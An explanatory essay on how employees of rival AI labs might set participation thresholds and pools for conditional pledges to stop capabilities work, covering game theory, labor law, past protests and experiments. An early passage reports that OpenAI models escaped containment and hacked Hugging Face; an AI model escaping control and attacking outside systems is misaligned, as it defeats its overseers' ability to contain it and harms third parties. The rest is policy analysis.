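# Choosing thresholds and participant pools for pledges among employees of rival AI labs

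## What a conditional pledge among AI lab employees is

A conditional pledge is a promise that binds the person making it only if a stated number or share of other people make the same promise. Crowdfunding works the same way, with backers paying only if the project reaches its target. AI labs are companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees' pledges are usually to stop capabilities work, which makes the models more powerful, as distinct from safety work. Some employees believe that the technology could escape human control and cause deaths on a huge scale, and that their employers are building it too fast, but most of them go on building it. A conditional pledge is a way for them to stop together when few would stop alone.

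### Stopping alone

A researcher who stops work alone may lose her salary, her job and any unvested stock, which the company has promised her but which she forfeits by leaving early. If she loses her job while in the United States on an H-1B work visa, she has 60 days to find another sponsor. The lab slows very little, because colleagues pick up her tasks. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* added that resigning also ends any bargaining power she had with her employer, since she no longer has any work to withhold.

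Even if she somehow took her whole lab with her, the other labs would carry on, and staff at each lab tend to think their own employer is more careful than the rivals who would overtake it. Executives face the same difficulty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described leaders who increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though no lab could slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped.

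Events in 2026 made such pledges a practical matter. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the work was going too fast, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times carried in September. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He also said, according to Fortune (2026), that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

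Coxon's case is also the best evidence that one person can have an effect. Within days of the resignation, researchers at three labs had voiced similar fears under their own names, and employees were urging their executives to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. It is hard to say how much of this the resignation caused, because the Hugging Face incident had already alarmed many of the same people. Fortune also noted that several researchers had left AI labs with public warnings in earlier years, evidently without halting the race.

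People who share Coxon's fears disagree about whether others should quit as he did. The blogger Scott Alexander called this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposed it. One of his objections is that it has no plan for what happens if the race continues. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works", and that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. A conditional pledge falls between these positions because its signers commit to stopping, but only once enough others have agreed to stop.

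### What the condition changes

Consider what a signature costs and buys. Let *c* be the cost to a researcher of stopping work, and *b* the worth to her of the slowdown that a large enough group would bring about, counting whatever value she puts on other people's safety. Let *T* be the participation threshold, the number of signers at which the pledge takes effect. If she stops alone, she pays *c* and gets roughly nothing. If she signs a conditional pledge, her result depends on how many others sign:

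- If the others fall at least two short of *T*, the pledge fails with or without her. She pays nothing.
- If exactly *T* − 1 others sign, she is the pivotal signer, the person whose signature decides the matter. Signing gives her *b* − *c*, and refusing gives her nothing.
- If *T* or more others sign, the slowdown happens anyway. Signing gives her *b* − *c*, while refusing gives her the whole of *b*.

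So the condition removes her fear of stopping for no result, but she is still tempted not to sign, because in the last case she does better by letting the others stop while she keeps her job. If *p* is her estimate of the chance that she is pivotal, and *q* is the chance that the others reach *T* without her, signing is worth it when *p*(*b* − *c*) is greater than *qc*. If she values the slowdown at five times what she would lose by stopping, and puts *p* at 10% and *q* at 30%, the left side is 0.4*c* and the right side is 0.3*c*, so she should sign. If she puts *p* at 5%, she should not. The calculation leaves out loyalty to colleagues, which real people also care about. It also assumes that signing itself does her no harm, which holds only if the employer cannot find out who signed.

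A larger group also has more leverage over the employer, because a lab that can replace one researcher may not be able to replace two hundred. A commentary from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, attributed the unusual power of AI staff to supply and demand, since so few people can do the work that losing them could destroy a lab. It cited a case in which employees threatened to leave en masse and got back a boss their board had fired.

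A conditional pledge helps only if employees want a joint stop. Some may keep working because they cannot coordinate a stop, and others because they think the world is better off with their lab in the race. Outsiders see the same behavior in both cases. A pledge can solve the coordination problem, but it gives the second group no reason to sign.

### From signature to trigger

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and organisers want to open a pledge with a threshold of 200 signatures. They first have to settle the pool, the group of people whose signatures count. Here the pool is the 1,000 researchers, which leaves out sales, legal and support staff. The 140th researcher to sign doesn't have to act yet. She goes to work as usual, and if the organisers keep her name secret, her manager doesn't know she signed. When the 200th person signs, the pledge reaches its trigger, the point at which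 the threshold is met and every signer is due to stop capabilities work for the agreed period. If signing stalls at 180, nobody has to stop work.

That last feature separates a pledge from an open letter. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, but promised nothing about their own work. According to The Irish Times, some AI workers were joking by September that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Someone who signs a conditional pledge may one day lose her job over it, so her signature is better evidence of how worried she is.

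The invented case leaves out several difficulties. Someone has to check, without alerting the lab, that each signer works there. Signers change jobs or change their minds, so the count can fall. Unless the organisers add some penalty, a signer who keeps working after the trigger risks only her reputation among the people who walked out.

### Two written proposals

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI risk, is the fuller of the two written plans that state a participation rule. Each signer would promise to stop "work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab signed the same statement. The post leaves N and K open. Its first suggestion for the labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba and DeepSeek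 are Chinese, and the proposer was unsure whether Western staff would still sign if the pledge left them out, or how freely Chinese staff could sign if it included them.

Under this plan, a signer could walk away by taking holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to the office and refusing to work on anything except safety. The proposer took the idea partly from biology, where researchers voluntarily stopped work towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

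The plan starts with a survey to find out whether lab employees would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what prevents them. If some version drew enough support, the organisers would build a secure website where signers would give their real names and prove where they work. Until the pledge was triggered, the site would keep the names confidential and publish a running tally for each lab under a masked label. The post gives sample figures of 27 for "Org. A", 98 for "Org. B" and 125 for "Org. C".

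If the three labs in that sample were the only ones in the pledge, an N of 25 would trigger it at once. With an N of 30, the pledge would need three more signers at Org. A, and the 223 signers at the other two labs would have to wait for them. With the labs' names masked, signers could still see that one lab was lagging and start planning leave as the lowest tally neared N, but organisers could not tell from the published figures which lab needed persuading.

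The proposer expected the pledge to have some benefit even if the trigger never came. A public count of people willing to take a personal risk would be a stronger signal than another letter, and a failed pledge would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself by showing that researchers were reluctant to act. But a low count could easily be used against the organisers. An executive could cite a count of 27 at a lab with thousands of employees as proof that hardly anyone there was worried, when the true cause was fear of exposure. That fear would be reasonable, because the proposer conceded that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Signers could revoke their pledges, and would have to if they left the lab they had signed for.

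The second plan is older and comes from a forum comment a few lines long. Its writer suggested offering a contract to the engineers at a chosen set of major labs. If at least 90% of the engineers at each lab signed by the end of 2024, all the signers would quit. Otherwise, each signer would receive $500.

The payment comes from what economists call a dominant assurance contract. Suppose a project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An organiser asks each of them for $80 and goes ahead only if all ten pay. Otherwise, she refunds everyone who agreed and gives each of them an extra $5. If anyone else refuses, a person gains $5 by agreeing. If everyone else agrees, that person gains $20 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. Agreeing is better in both cases, so nobody gains by leaving the others to pay.

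This logic is weaker when applied to AI labs. If the threshold is 90% instead of everyone, an engineer who expects enough others to sign can refuse, keep her job and still see the labs lose most of their staff. She also has far more at stake than $80, so the contract attracts her only if she values the joint walkout above her career. An engineer who has no intention of quitting, but is sure that the count will fall short, can also sign and collect the $500. If the contract failed, the sponsor would owe $500,000 for every thousand signatures and could not tell from the total how many signers had meant to quit.

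### Whether anyone has opened one

As of 4 December 2026, nobody appears to have opened a pledge with a stated threshold among AI lab employees. A pledge that followed the May design would be easy to notice because its tallies would be public. But a private pledge could be circulating without outsiders knowing, in the encrypted chats where much of this organising happens.

The most likely host for a conditional pledge would be the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced two days after Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, its aims are stronger safeguards and helping workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that by mid-November the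 Coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways of organising, but he mentioned no pledge or threshold.

Alexander preferred unions or something close to them, and one of his examples resembles a conditional pledge between groups. Staff at OpenAI who objected to a risky model design could ask organised staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it instead. If the answer was yes, neither company would need to fear that the other would race ahead. He set no number for either side. He also reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October over a leak, on accusations he thought were probably false. If he is right, anyone drafting a pledge has reason to take secrecy seriously. Others, such as Wiblin, want louder and more individual pressure. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, written around the start of December,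 he encouraged staff to object openly and sometimes to quit, because companies fear losing employees who come to see them as the bad guys.

Anyone who opens a pledge has to decide how high to set the threshold and whom to count towards it, and the figures suggested so far differ widely on both. Alexander thinks a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to quit. The forum comment required 90% of engineers at every lab on the list.

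## Thresholds too low to matter

If a pledge triggers with too few signers, the lab can fire them, or ignore them and keep working. The protective minimum is the smallest number of participants that an employer can't easily punish or replace. The effective minimum is the smallest number whose action would noticeably slow the work or influence the employer.

Suppose the invented lab with 1,000 researchers could fire 40 of them and fill their jobs within a few months, but firing 60 would bring lawsuits, bad press and a wave of resignations. Its protective minimum is then around 60. Suppose too that if 60 researchers stopped work, managers would cancel some side projects, move those teams to the next big model and finish it on time. The schedule would start to slip only when about 200 people stopped, so that is the effective minimum. If a pledge triggered at 100, the signers would keep their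 jobs, but the model would still be finished on time.

At another lab the protective minimum could be the higher number. If only a dozen people know how to run the training software, they could delay the next model by stopping work. But the lab might still fire all twelve as a warning to everyone else and accept the delay while it trains replacements. A threshold therefore has to be at least as high as the larger number. Both numbers also depend on who signs, since a pledge that fills up with safety staff first could reach 200 signatures without taking anyone off capabilities work.

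### Protection in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to "concerted activity". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act, defines this as two or more employees acting together over their terms and conditions of employment. One employee trying to get others to act also qualifies, so the law could cover an organiser before anyone else has signed. Employees have this right even without a union. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* gives the example of workers who walked out of a non-union workplace because it was too cold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that their employer could not fire them.

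An employer can't fire people who strike for better pay or conditions, but it can hire others to do their jobs. Only people striking against an unfair labor practice, such as the illegal firing of an organiser, are entitled to their jobs back even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements. So for an ordinary strike, the minimum number of strikers needed to protect their jobs depends mostly on how hard they are to replace. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI labs would also hesitate to fire striking researchers because the firings would make national news.

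Workers also lose protection if they stay at the workplace and refuse to work, or if they plan to strike, return and strike again. One option in the May proposal, coming to the office and refusing everything except safety work, looks close to a sit-down strike. Staying at home would probably be safer. The act doesn't cover supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, fire, discipline or direct others. Leading a small research team doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor, but some of the most senior signers could have no protection.

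The biggest difficulty is the aim of a pledge, because it affects whether the National Labor Relations Act protects the pledge. In July 2026, NLRB lawyers advised on the case of two Microsoft employees who were fired after holding a protest on its campus against the company's ties with Israel. Their memo, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190* (2026), concluded that the firings were lawful because the protest did not aim to improve working conditions. The protesters' invitation linked indirectly to a petition with one demand about employees' safety, but the lawyers thought this connection too weak. They also cited earlier decisions that the act does not protect efforts to change a company's direction or product.

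A pledge to stop making models more powerful is an effort to change the product, so on the memo's reasoning, a lab could probably fire everyone who acted on it. The memo is advice to a regional office, not a ruling, but the Board itself looked for a workplace aim in August when it decided that Whole Foods could discipline staff for wearing "Black Lives Matter" clothing, as Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing ‘Black Lives Matter’* (2026) reported. The Board's general counsel intends to narrow protection further by having a 2024 decision overturned. Under that decision, a protest qualifies if improving working conditions is even a minor aim. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Advice Memo Clears Employer In Political Protest Firings* (2026) warned employers that all this could change under a new administration.

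Signers could give the pledge a workplace aim. Astral Codex Ten suggested recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because it would automate the researchers' jobs. Safety team staffing and whistleblower protection might also qualify. The argument that AI could kill everyone, researchers included, probably would not, because a general disaster counts as a workplace matter only if it would harm working conditions more than it harms everything else. But an employer can grant a workplace aim without pausing. If researchers who want a pause strike for job guarantees, the lab can offer the guarantees and keep building.

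A cross-lab pledge may also expose its signers to discipline. The law firm Littler summarised older NLRB guidance under which employers may discipline people who leave work over an issue the employer does not control. Anthropic's managers can slow Anthropic down, but they can't grant a demand that OpenAI or the US government do something.

### Protection for DeepMind's London staff

In the UK, two people who walk out on their own have much less protection, because protection depends on a union calling the strike properly. The Local Government Association's *Law and trade disputes* explains that a union can lose its legal immunity if it doesn't ballot its members and notify the employer. It can also lose immunity by striking in support of workers at another employer, which would make a joint strike across labs risky. Since February 2026, according to CMS's *Employment Rights Act tracker*,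 unions have had to give 10 days' notice, and a successful ballot has lasted 12 months. Under the rules Chambers described early that year, at least half of those balloted also had to vote, although the government planned to drop that requirement.

Until February, employees who went on strike under these rules lost their protection from dismissal after 12 weeks. The protection now lasts as long as the strike does, according to the government guidance *Your rights when taking part in industrial action*. But even if 200 people in London had signed a secret pledge, triggering it could not lead straight to a protected strike, because a union would first have to hold a ballot and notify Google.

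The aim of a strike is also a problem. *Part V Industrial action*, the part of the statute that defines a trade dispute, requires the dispute to relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. In 1983 a telecoms engineers' union said that it feared redundancies. According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the Court of Appeal read the union's documents and concluded that the union probably could not show that this fear, rather than its political objections to government policy, was behind the dispute. A court could reach the same conclusion about researchers who said they were striking over automation of their jobs if their group chats were mostly about extinction.

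In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, a figure that excludes colleagues who had not joined. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by 1 December an election was on the way for about 1,200 staff.

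Recognition would cover bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Business strategy, which would include how fast to build the next model, is understood to be out of scope, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. But the staff also want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. This is easier to present as a workplace matter than a demand to slow down would be, because it concerns people's own duties. If they won this right, and Google respected it, the minimum number of people needed for protection when refusing a project would fall to one.

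### Fifty protesters at Google

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days, Alba and Love (2024) reported, and about 20 more the following week, according to National Review. The commonly cited total of about 50 comes from No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the protests. Google confirmed the further firings but did not say how many there were.

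Some of those fired said they had never entered the protest. They filed a complaint with the NLRB, arguing that their working conditions included building software for governments such as Israel's, as The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024) reported. Two and a half years later, HR News could find no public outcome. Even if they win, a remedy that takes years is of little use to someone who wants to affect the next model.

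The 50 people Google fired were clearly below the protective minimum at a company whose parent had about 180,000 employees. But 50 may be enough elsewhere. Google said it fired them for disrupting offices and making colleagues feel unsafe, a reason it would not have had if they had stayed at home. It could also do without them, whereas 50 people who all trained the same frontier model would have been much harder to replace.

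### What worked against Project Maven

A pledge can keep its signers safe without changing company policy. *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (The National, 2026) reports a DeepMind employee's claim that hundreds of staff had signed petitions against military work and leadership had ignored them. More than 600 Google employees opposed a 2026 deal to let the Pentagon use the company's models for classified work, but Google went ahead with it. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who spent a year organising at DeepMind before she resigned in October, concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

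The usual counterexample is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* recounts that thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it in 2018, and that management let the contract expire and published a set of ethical principles for AI. Press reports at the time said the employees' letter had over 3,000 signatures in April and about 4,000 by May, and Gizmodo counted about a dozen resignations. Google told staff of the decision not to renew in June, and the contract ended in 2019.

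A dozen resignations could not have slowed Google, and the people who signed the letter had not threatened to stop work. The pressure probably came from embarrassment and the fear that more people would leave or refuse to join. It also helped that the contract Google gave up was initially worth only around $9 million, according to reports, a tiny sum for the company, although it had hoped for larger deals to follow. A refusal to work may have mattered too. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had declined to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts, and that the company had postponed it. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed.

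The effective minimum therefore depends on the size of the demand. Four thousand signatures and a dozen resignations were enough to end Google's small Maven contract. A frontier lab would surely hold out against far more pressure before agreeing to stop capabilities work, because that work is what its investors are funding. Even the Maven victory was limited, since the programme continued without Google, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that the US has used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

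The threat that got OpenAI's fired chief executive reinstated in 2023 doesn't show how many signatures are needed either. *OpenAI Basically Unionizes* (Wolfe, 2023) reports that 749 of 770 employees signed it, but a much smaller group might have been enough.

### Compute and AI agents

A sceptic could object that researchers are losing the power to slow the work. If progress comes mainly from bigger computers and more data, a lab that loses 200 people can keep training larger models. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) do the research, the lab needs even fewer people. Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers who succeed in automating research lose their leverage before anyone else does. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin as soon as 2027.

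The labs' figures give the objection some support. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

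Both companies attach caveats. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people supervise that work. People direct OpenAI's system and still set the research priorities, and someone had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The code figure is easy to misread because writing code is only part of building a model. Someone also has to decide what to try and notice when a result is wrong. Companies that could replace their researchers with computers would have no reason to offer some of them the billion-dollar pay packages Lovely describes.

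Automation's effect on a pledge depends on whether the agents keep working when people stop. In the invented lab, with no agents, 200 of the 1,000 researchers do 20% of the work. If agents that need no supervision take over a quarter of all the work, those 200 do only 15%, and it takes 267 researchers to remove 20%. If such agents do half the work, it takes 400. But if every agent stops when the researcher directing it stops, the effective minimum stays at 200. The caveats suggest that the labs are still closer to this last case, although nobody outside them can tell how close. Automation might even lower the number for a while, if a small group comes to supervise most of the agents.

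A threshold that is right today could therefore be too low by next year, and the protective minimum could rise too, because agents can also replace strikers. Organisers could make signatures expire after, say, six months and set the threshold again each time. Raising the threshold is easier than lowering it, because someone who agreed to stop work alongside 199 colleagues would usually be happy to do so alongside 266, but someone who agreed to 266 may not feel safe with 199.

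### Borrowed percentages

Organisers sometimes look for a ready-made number, such as the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's well-known 3.5% rule. It holds that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part. The rule grew out of Chenoweth's work with Maria Stephan for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Chenoweth measured participation at each campaign's peak. In a lab of 1,000 employees, 3.5% would be 35 people.

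In a 2020 update, Chenoweth warned against treating the figure as a law, noting that two campaigns failed despite passing it, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and that most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. The figure describes past campaigns, and participation may partly be a result of success, since people join movements that look likely to win. It also has little bearing on a firm. When 3.5% of a country marches, soldiers and officials see their own relatives in the crowd and may stop obeying orders. A lab that loses 35 of its 1,000 researchers has an ordinary staffing problem, unless those 35 are unusually hard to replace.

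In an experiment published in *Science* in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues showed people in ten online groups of 20 to 30 a picture of a face and had them try to agree with a partner on a name for it. Participants earned money when their names matched and lost money when they did not, and each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to keep insisting on a different name. When these people made up about 25% of the group or more, everyone else tended to switch, but smaller minorities failed to change the name.

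Players in this game lost nothing by switching once enough others had switched, and nobody cared which name won. A researcher who stops work at a lab makes a large sacrifice however many colleagues do the same, and her employer is trying to prevent it. The 25% figure might apply to habits of speech, such as whether people admit at lunch that they think the company is going too fast. If a quarter of a team began to say so openly, others might find it normal to join in. That could help recruit signers, but it doesn't follow that a strike by 250 of the 1,000 researchers would work.

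### Cooperating without knowing the number

Nobody knows the effective minimum at any real lab, and not knowing it can be enough to stop people cooperating. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with groups of ten players who could each give up to 20 chips to a common fund. If the group gave too little, everyone lost a large part of their money. Most groups reached the target when players knew it was 150 chips, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about how much money they would lose made little difference.

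Suppose researchers think the effective minimum at the invented lab is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 300. Suppose also that each of them would lose *c* by stopping work and gain 5*c* from a successful slowdown. Once more than 100 people have stopped, one more person raises the chance of success by one in 200. This is worth 0.025*c* to her, far less than the *c* she would lose, so she keeps working. If everyone knew the minimum was exactly 200, the 200th person would gain the full 5*c* by stopping.

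A pledge can restore some of that certainty by stating a threshold. If it triggers at 200, the pivotal signer decides whether 200 people stop or none do, and 200 people have a 50% chance of being enough. Her signature is worth 2.5*c*, which is more than she gives up. But she may still refuse, because with the earlier estimates of 10% for *p* and 30% for *q*, a 50% chance of success cuts her expected gain from signing to 0.15*c*, while her expected loss is still 0.3*c*. She would need to think success at least 80% likely, which means a threshold of 260 if her other estimates stay the same.

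Setting the threshold at 200 doesn't ensure that 200 people are enough, either. If the pledge triggers and the lab carries on, the signers will have made their sacrifice for nothing, and the next pledge will be harder to fill. In the experiments, the players' target was fixed, but an employer that learns 200 people may stop work can hire, reorganise or automate until it can manage without them.

Organisers could narrow the range of estimates before choosing a threshold. In a 2014 follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the target was. Cooperation often survived when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. People who schedule training runs have a better idea than outsiders of how many absences would delay a model, and organisers could ask them in confidence. If their answers still ran from 101 to 300, a threshold of 300 would be the safest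 choice for anyone worried about stopping work for nothing, but also the least likely to be reached.

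## Thresholds too high to be reached

A pledge with a threshold of 300 will never take effect if only 250 people will ever sign. Reachable support is the largest number of people who would sign a given pledge under the best realistic conditions, such as soon after a frightening incident, with good secrecy and with friends already on the list. More people would sign a pledge to stop work for two weeks than for six months. Support also depends on the threshold itself, because someone too scared to walk out with 50 colleagues may be willing to do it with 500. Organisers therefore have to ask people about a specific pledge, and the answers will probably overstate support, since saying yes in a survey carries no risk.

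Open letters are only a rough guide to how many employees would join a pledge. Many people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would presumably refuse to stop work, but a secret pledge might attract people who would never sign a public letter.

### The argument for aiming high

The first reason to set a high threshold is that a large group is harder to punish. But once the group is large enough to protect its members, extra signers add little safety, and waiting for them is risky because the list of names exists for longer and each new signer could leak its existence.

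The second reason is that a high threshold is supposed to make each signature more likely to be decisive. Suppose a researcher on a team of ten thinks each of the other nine has a 60% chance of signing. As before, she values the slowdown at five times *c*, her cost of stopping. The last column of the table shows how much she expects to gain by signing rather than refusing.

| Threshold | Chance that she is the pivotal signer | Chance that the others reach it without her | Gain from signing |
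|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 17% | 73% | −0.06*c* |
| 8 of 10 | 16% | 7% | +0.57*c* |
| 10 of 10 | 1% | 0% | +0.04*c* |

Her chance of being pivotal is almost the same at thresholds of 5 and 8, and nearly zero at 10. Signing is still much more attractive at 8 than at 5, because the higher threshold removes most of her chance to free-ride, meaning to keep her job while the others stop. The third reason for aiming high is that at 10 she can't free-ride at all. If anyone refuses, nobody stops, and if everyone else signs, her choice decides whether they stop.

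If all ten researchers did this calculation, the 60% would change. With a threshold of 8, signing looks good, so more of them would sign, until free-riding became tempting again. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed all-or-nothing games of this kind in 1984, concentrating on an equilibrium in which everyone contributes with the same probability and nobody would do better by changing her decision. For these ten researchers, that probability is about 59% with a threshold of 5, 89% with a threshold of 8 and 100% with a threshold of 10. The pledge would then trigger 82%, 92% and 100% of the time.

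Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman published a similarly hopeful result in 1989 for projects to which people can give any amount. They assumed that the organiser refunds everyone if the total falls short, and that nobody chooses a strategy when another would always do at least as well and sometimes better. Under these assumptions, the group raises exactly the target in every stable outcome.

### Every abstainer's veto

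Both results assume that every member of the group wants the project enough to contribute. Suppose two of the ten researchers won't pledge because they want their lab to win the race. Reachable support is then 8. A threshold of 8 works very well, since each of the eight willing researchers knows that she is needed, but a threshold of 9 can never be met. In theory, the best threshold is one below an impossible one, and organisers don't know exactly how many researchers are willing.

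Large groups make this worse. If each of 1,000 researchers were 99.9% certain to sign, the chance of getting all of them would be only 37%. With a 90% threshold, 101 abstainers are enough to block the pledge, even if none of them oppose it. Some will be on parental leave, some will have just joined, some will be worried about a visa, and some will suspect that management set up the sign-up page as a trap. The old forum proposal required 90% at each lab, so just over a tenth of the engineers at the lab whose engineers were least worried could have blocked it.

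Unanimity is also hard to make believable. Alberti and Cartwright (2016), in *Full Agreement and the Provision of Threshold Public Goods*, ran games in which a group got nothing unless all its members proposed the same division of the cost. With some practice, groups did better under this rule, as one would expect if people contribute more when they know their contribution is essential. But Alberti and Cartwright pointed out that the rule needs an institution to stop anyone going ahead without agreement. Such an institution exists when residents need unanimous consent to alter their apartment building, but not in climate negotiations, because Europe can cut its emissions whatever the United States does.

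Researchers are in the same position as the countries. If 950 of them signed a pledge that required all 1,000, they could drop the rule and stop work anyway. The other 50 know this, so they can hold out and expect the rest to go ahead, which brings back the free-riding that unanimity was meant to prevent. The same problem arises with any very high threshold that organisers might later lower.

### Experiments that raised the threshold

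In Cadsby and Maynes (1999), *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, students in groups of ten each received 10 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common fund. If the fund reached the threshold, which was 25, 50 or 75 tokens, every player received the same reward, including those who had given nothing. Most groups played 25 rounds. Because a higher threshold requires more from each player, the analysis separated the effect of the threshold from that of the net reward, which is the reward minus an equal share of the threshold.

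When players lost their tokens if the fund fell short, raising the threshold from 25 to 75 tokens while holding the net reward constant was associated with about 2.5 fewer successes in the last five rounds. When players got their tokens back, the estimated effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only seven of the 45 sessions used the 75-token threshold, so the estimates for high thresholds are rough.

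Refunds kept people giving, but often not quite enough to reach the threshold. Two groups had refunds, a threshold of 75 tokens and a net reward of only 2.5 tokens each. One group raised an average of 72 tokens a round but reached 75 in only two of 25 rounds. The other averaged 67 and reached 75 in three. Players kept trying to give slightly less than their share. With larger rewards, two other groups reached 75 in ten and nine rounds.

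A signature is all or nothing, so the most relevant sessions are those in which each player had to give all ten tokens or none, and half the group, five players, had to give. With a reward of 30 tokens, one group without refunds succeeded in 1 of 25 rounds and another in 2. A group with refunds did much better, succeeding in 10, but it still failed 60% of the time even though everyone would have gained from success.

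An earlier experiment appears to favour high thresholds more strongly, but its reward grew with the threshold. Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker found in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (1989) that refunds helped most when the threshold was high. A player who paid an equal share gained more than twice as much from just reaching the highest threshold as from just reaching the lowest. Cadsby and Maynes concluded that the bigger reward explained the improvement.

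How much people want the outcome seems to matter more than how high the threshold is. A meta-analysis by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks (2000), summarised in Alberti and Cartwright's *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (2010), found that groups did better when the total reward was larger relative to the threshold. They also did better when the threshold was small relative to what players owned, but that effect was not statistically significant. In Croson and Marks's own experiment, groups of five had to raise 125 tokens. They succeeded in 33% of rounds when each player's reward was 30 tokens, 59% when it was 50 and 63% when it was 75. Success rates of 40% to 60% are typical of this kind of game.

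Alberti and Cartwright then varied the share of their tokens that players had to give up. Their games all had refunds, and the total reward was always twice the threshold. Groups of five succeeded in 70% of rounds when reaching the threshold took 18% of the group's tokens, 50% when it took 45%, and 71% when it took 91%. The 45% threshold was the hardest to reach because players could free-ride and had a good reason to, whereas at 91% they gave nearly all their tokens.

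This is the best experimental evidence for near-unanimous thresholds, but it is thin. Each condition had only four or five groups, and the differences over all 25 rounds fell just short of statistical significance. The abstract of the published version, Cartwright and Alberti (2015), leads with a narrower finding, that contributions varied less when players had either little or a lot to spare. The players were students who would all have earned more by cooperating, and they had 25 tries. A lab will contain people who don't want the pledge to succeed, and a walkout that goes badly will be hard to repeat.

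### What a refund is worth to a researcher

The condition in a pledge works like a refund, so a high threshold would probably put off fewer people than it did in the games without refunds. Promising refunds also raised contributions outside the laboratory, in an experiment that varied the letters a university sent to 3,000 households to raise money for a project (List and Lucking-Riley 2002, *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*).

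But a researcher can't get her secrecy back. If her employer learns that she signed, she may lose her job even if the pledge never triggers. In the ten-person team, signing with a threshold of 10 was worth only 0.04*c* to her. If being found out would be as bad for her as stopping work, a 5% chance of it would make her refuse. With a threshold of 8, she would refuse only if the chance were above 57%. So a small risk of exposure most easily ruins pledges with very high thresholds, and a pledge that leaks becomes more like the games in which players lost their tokens.

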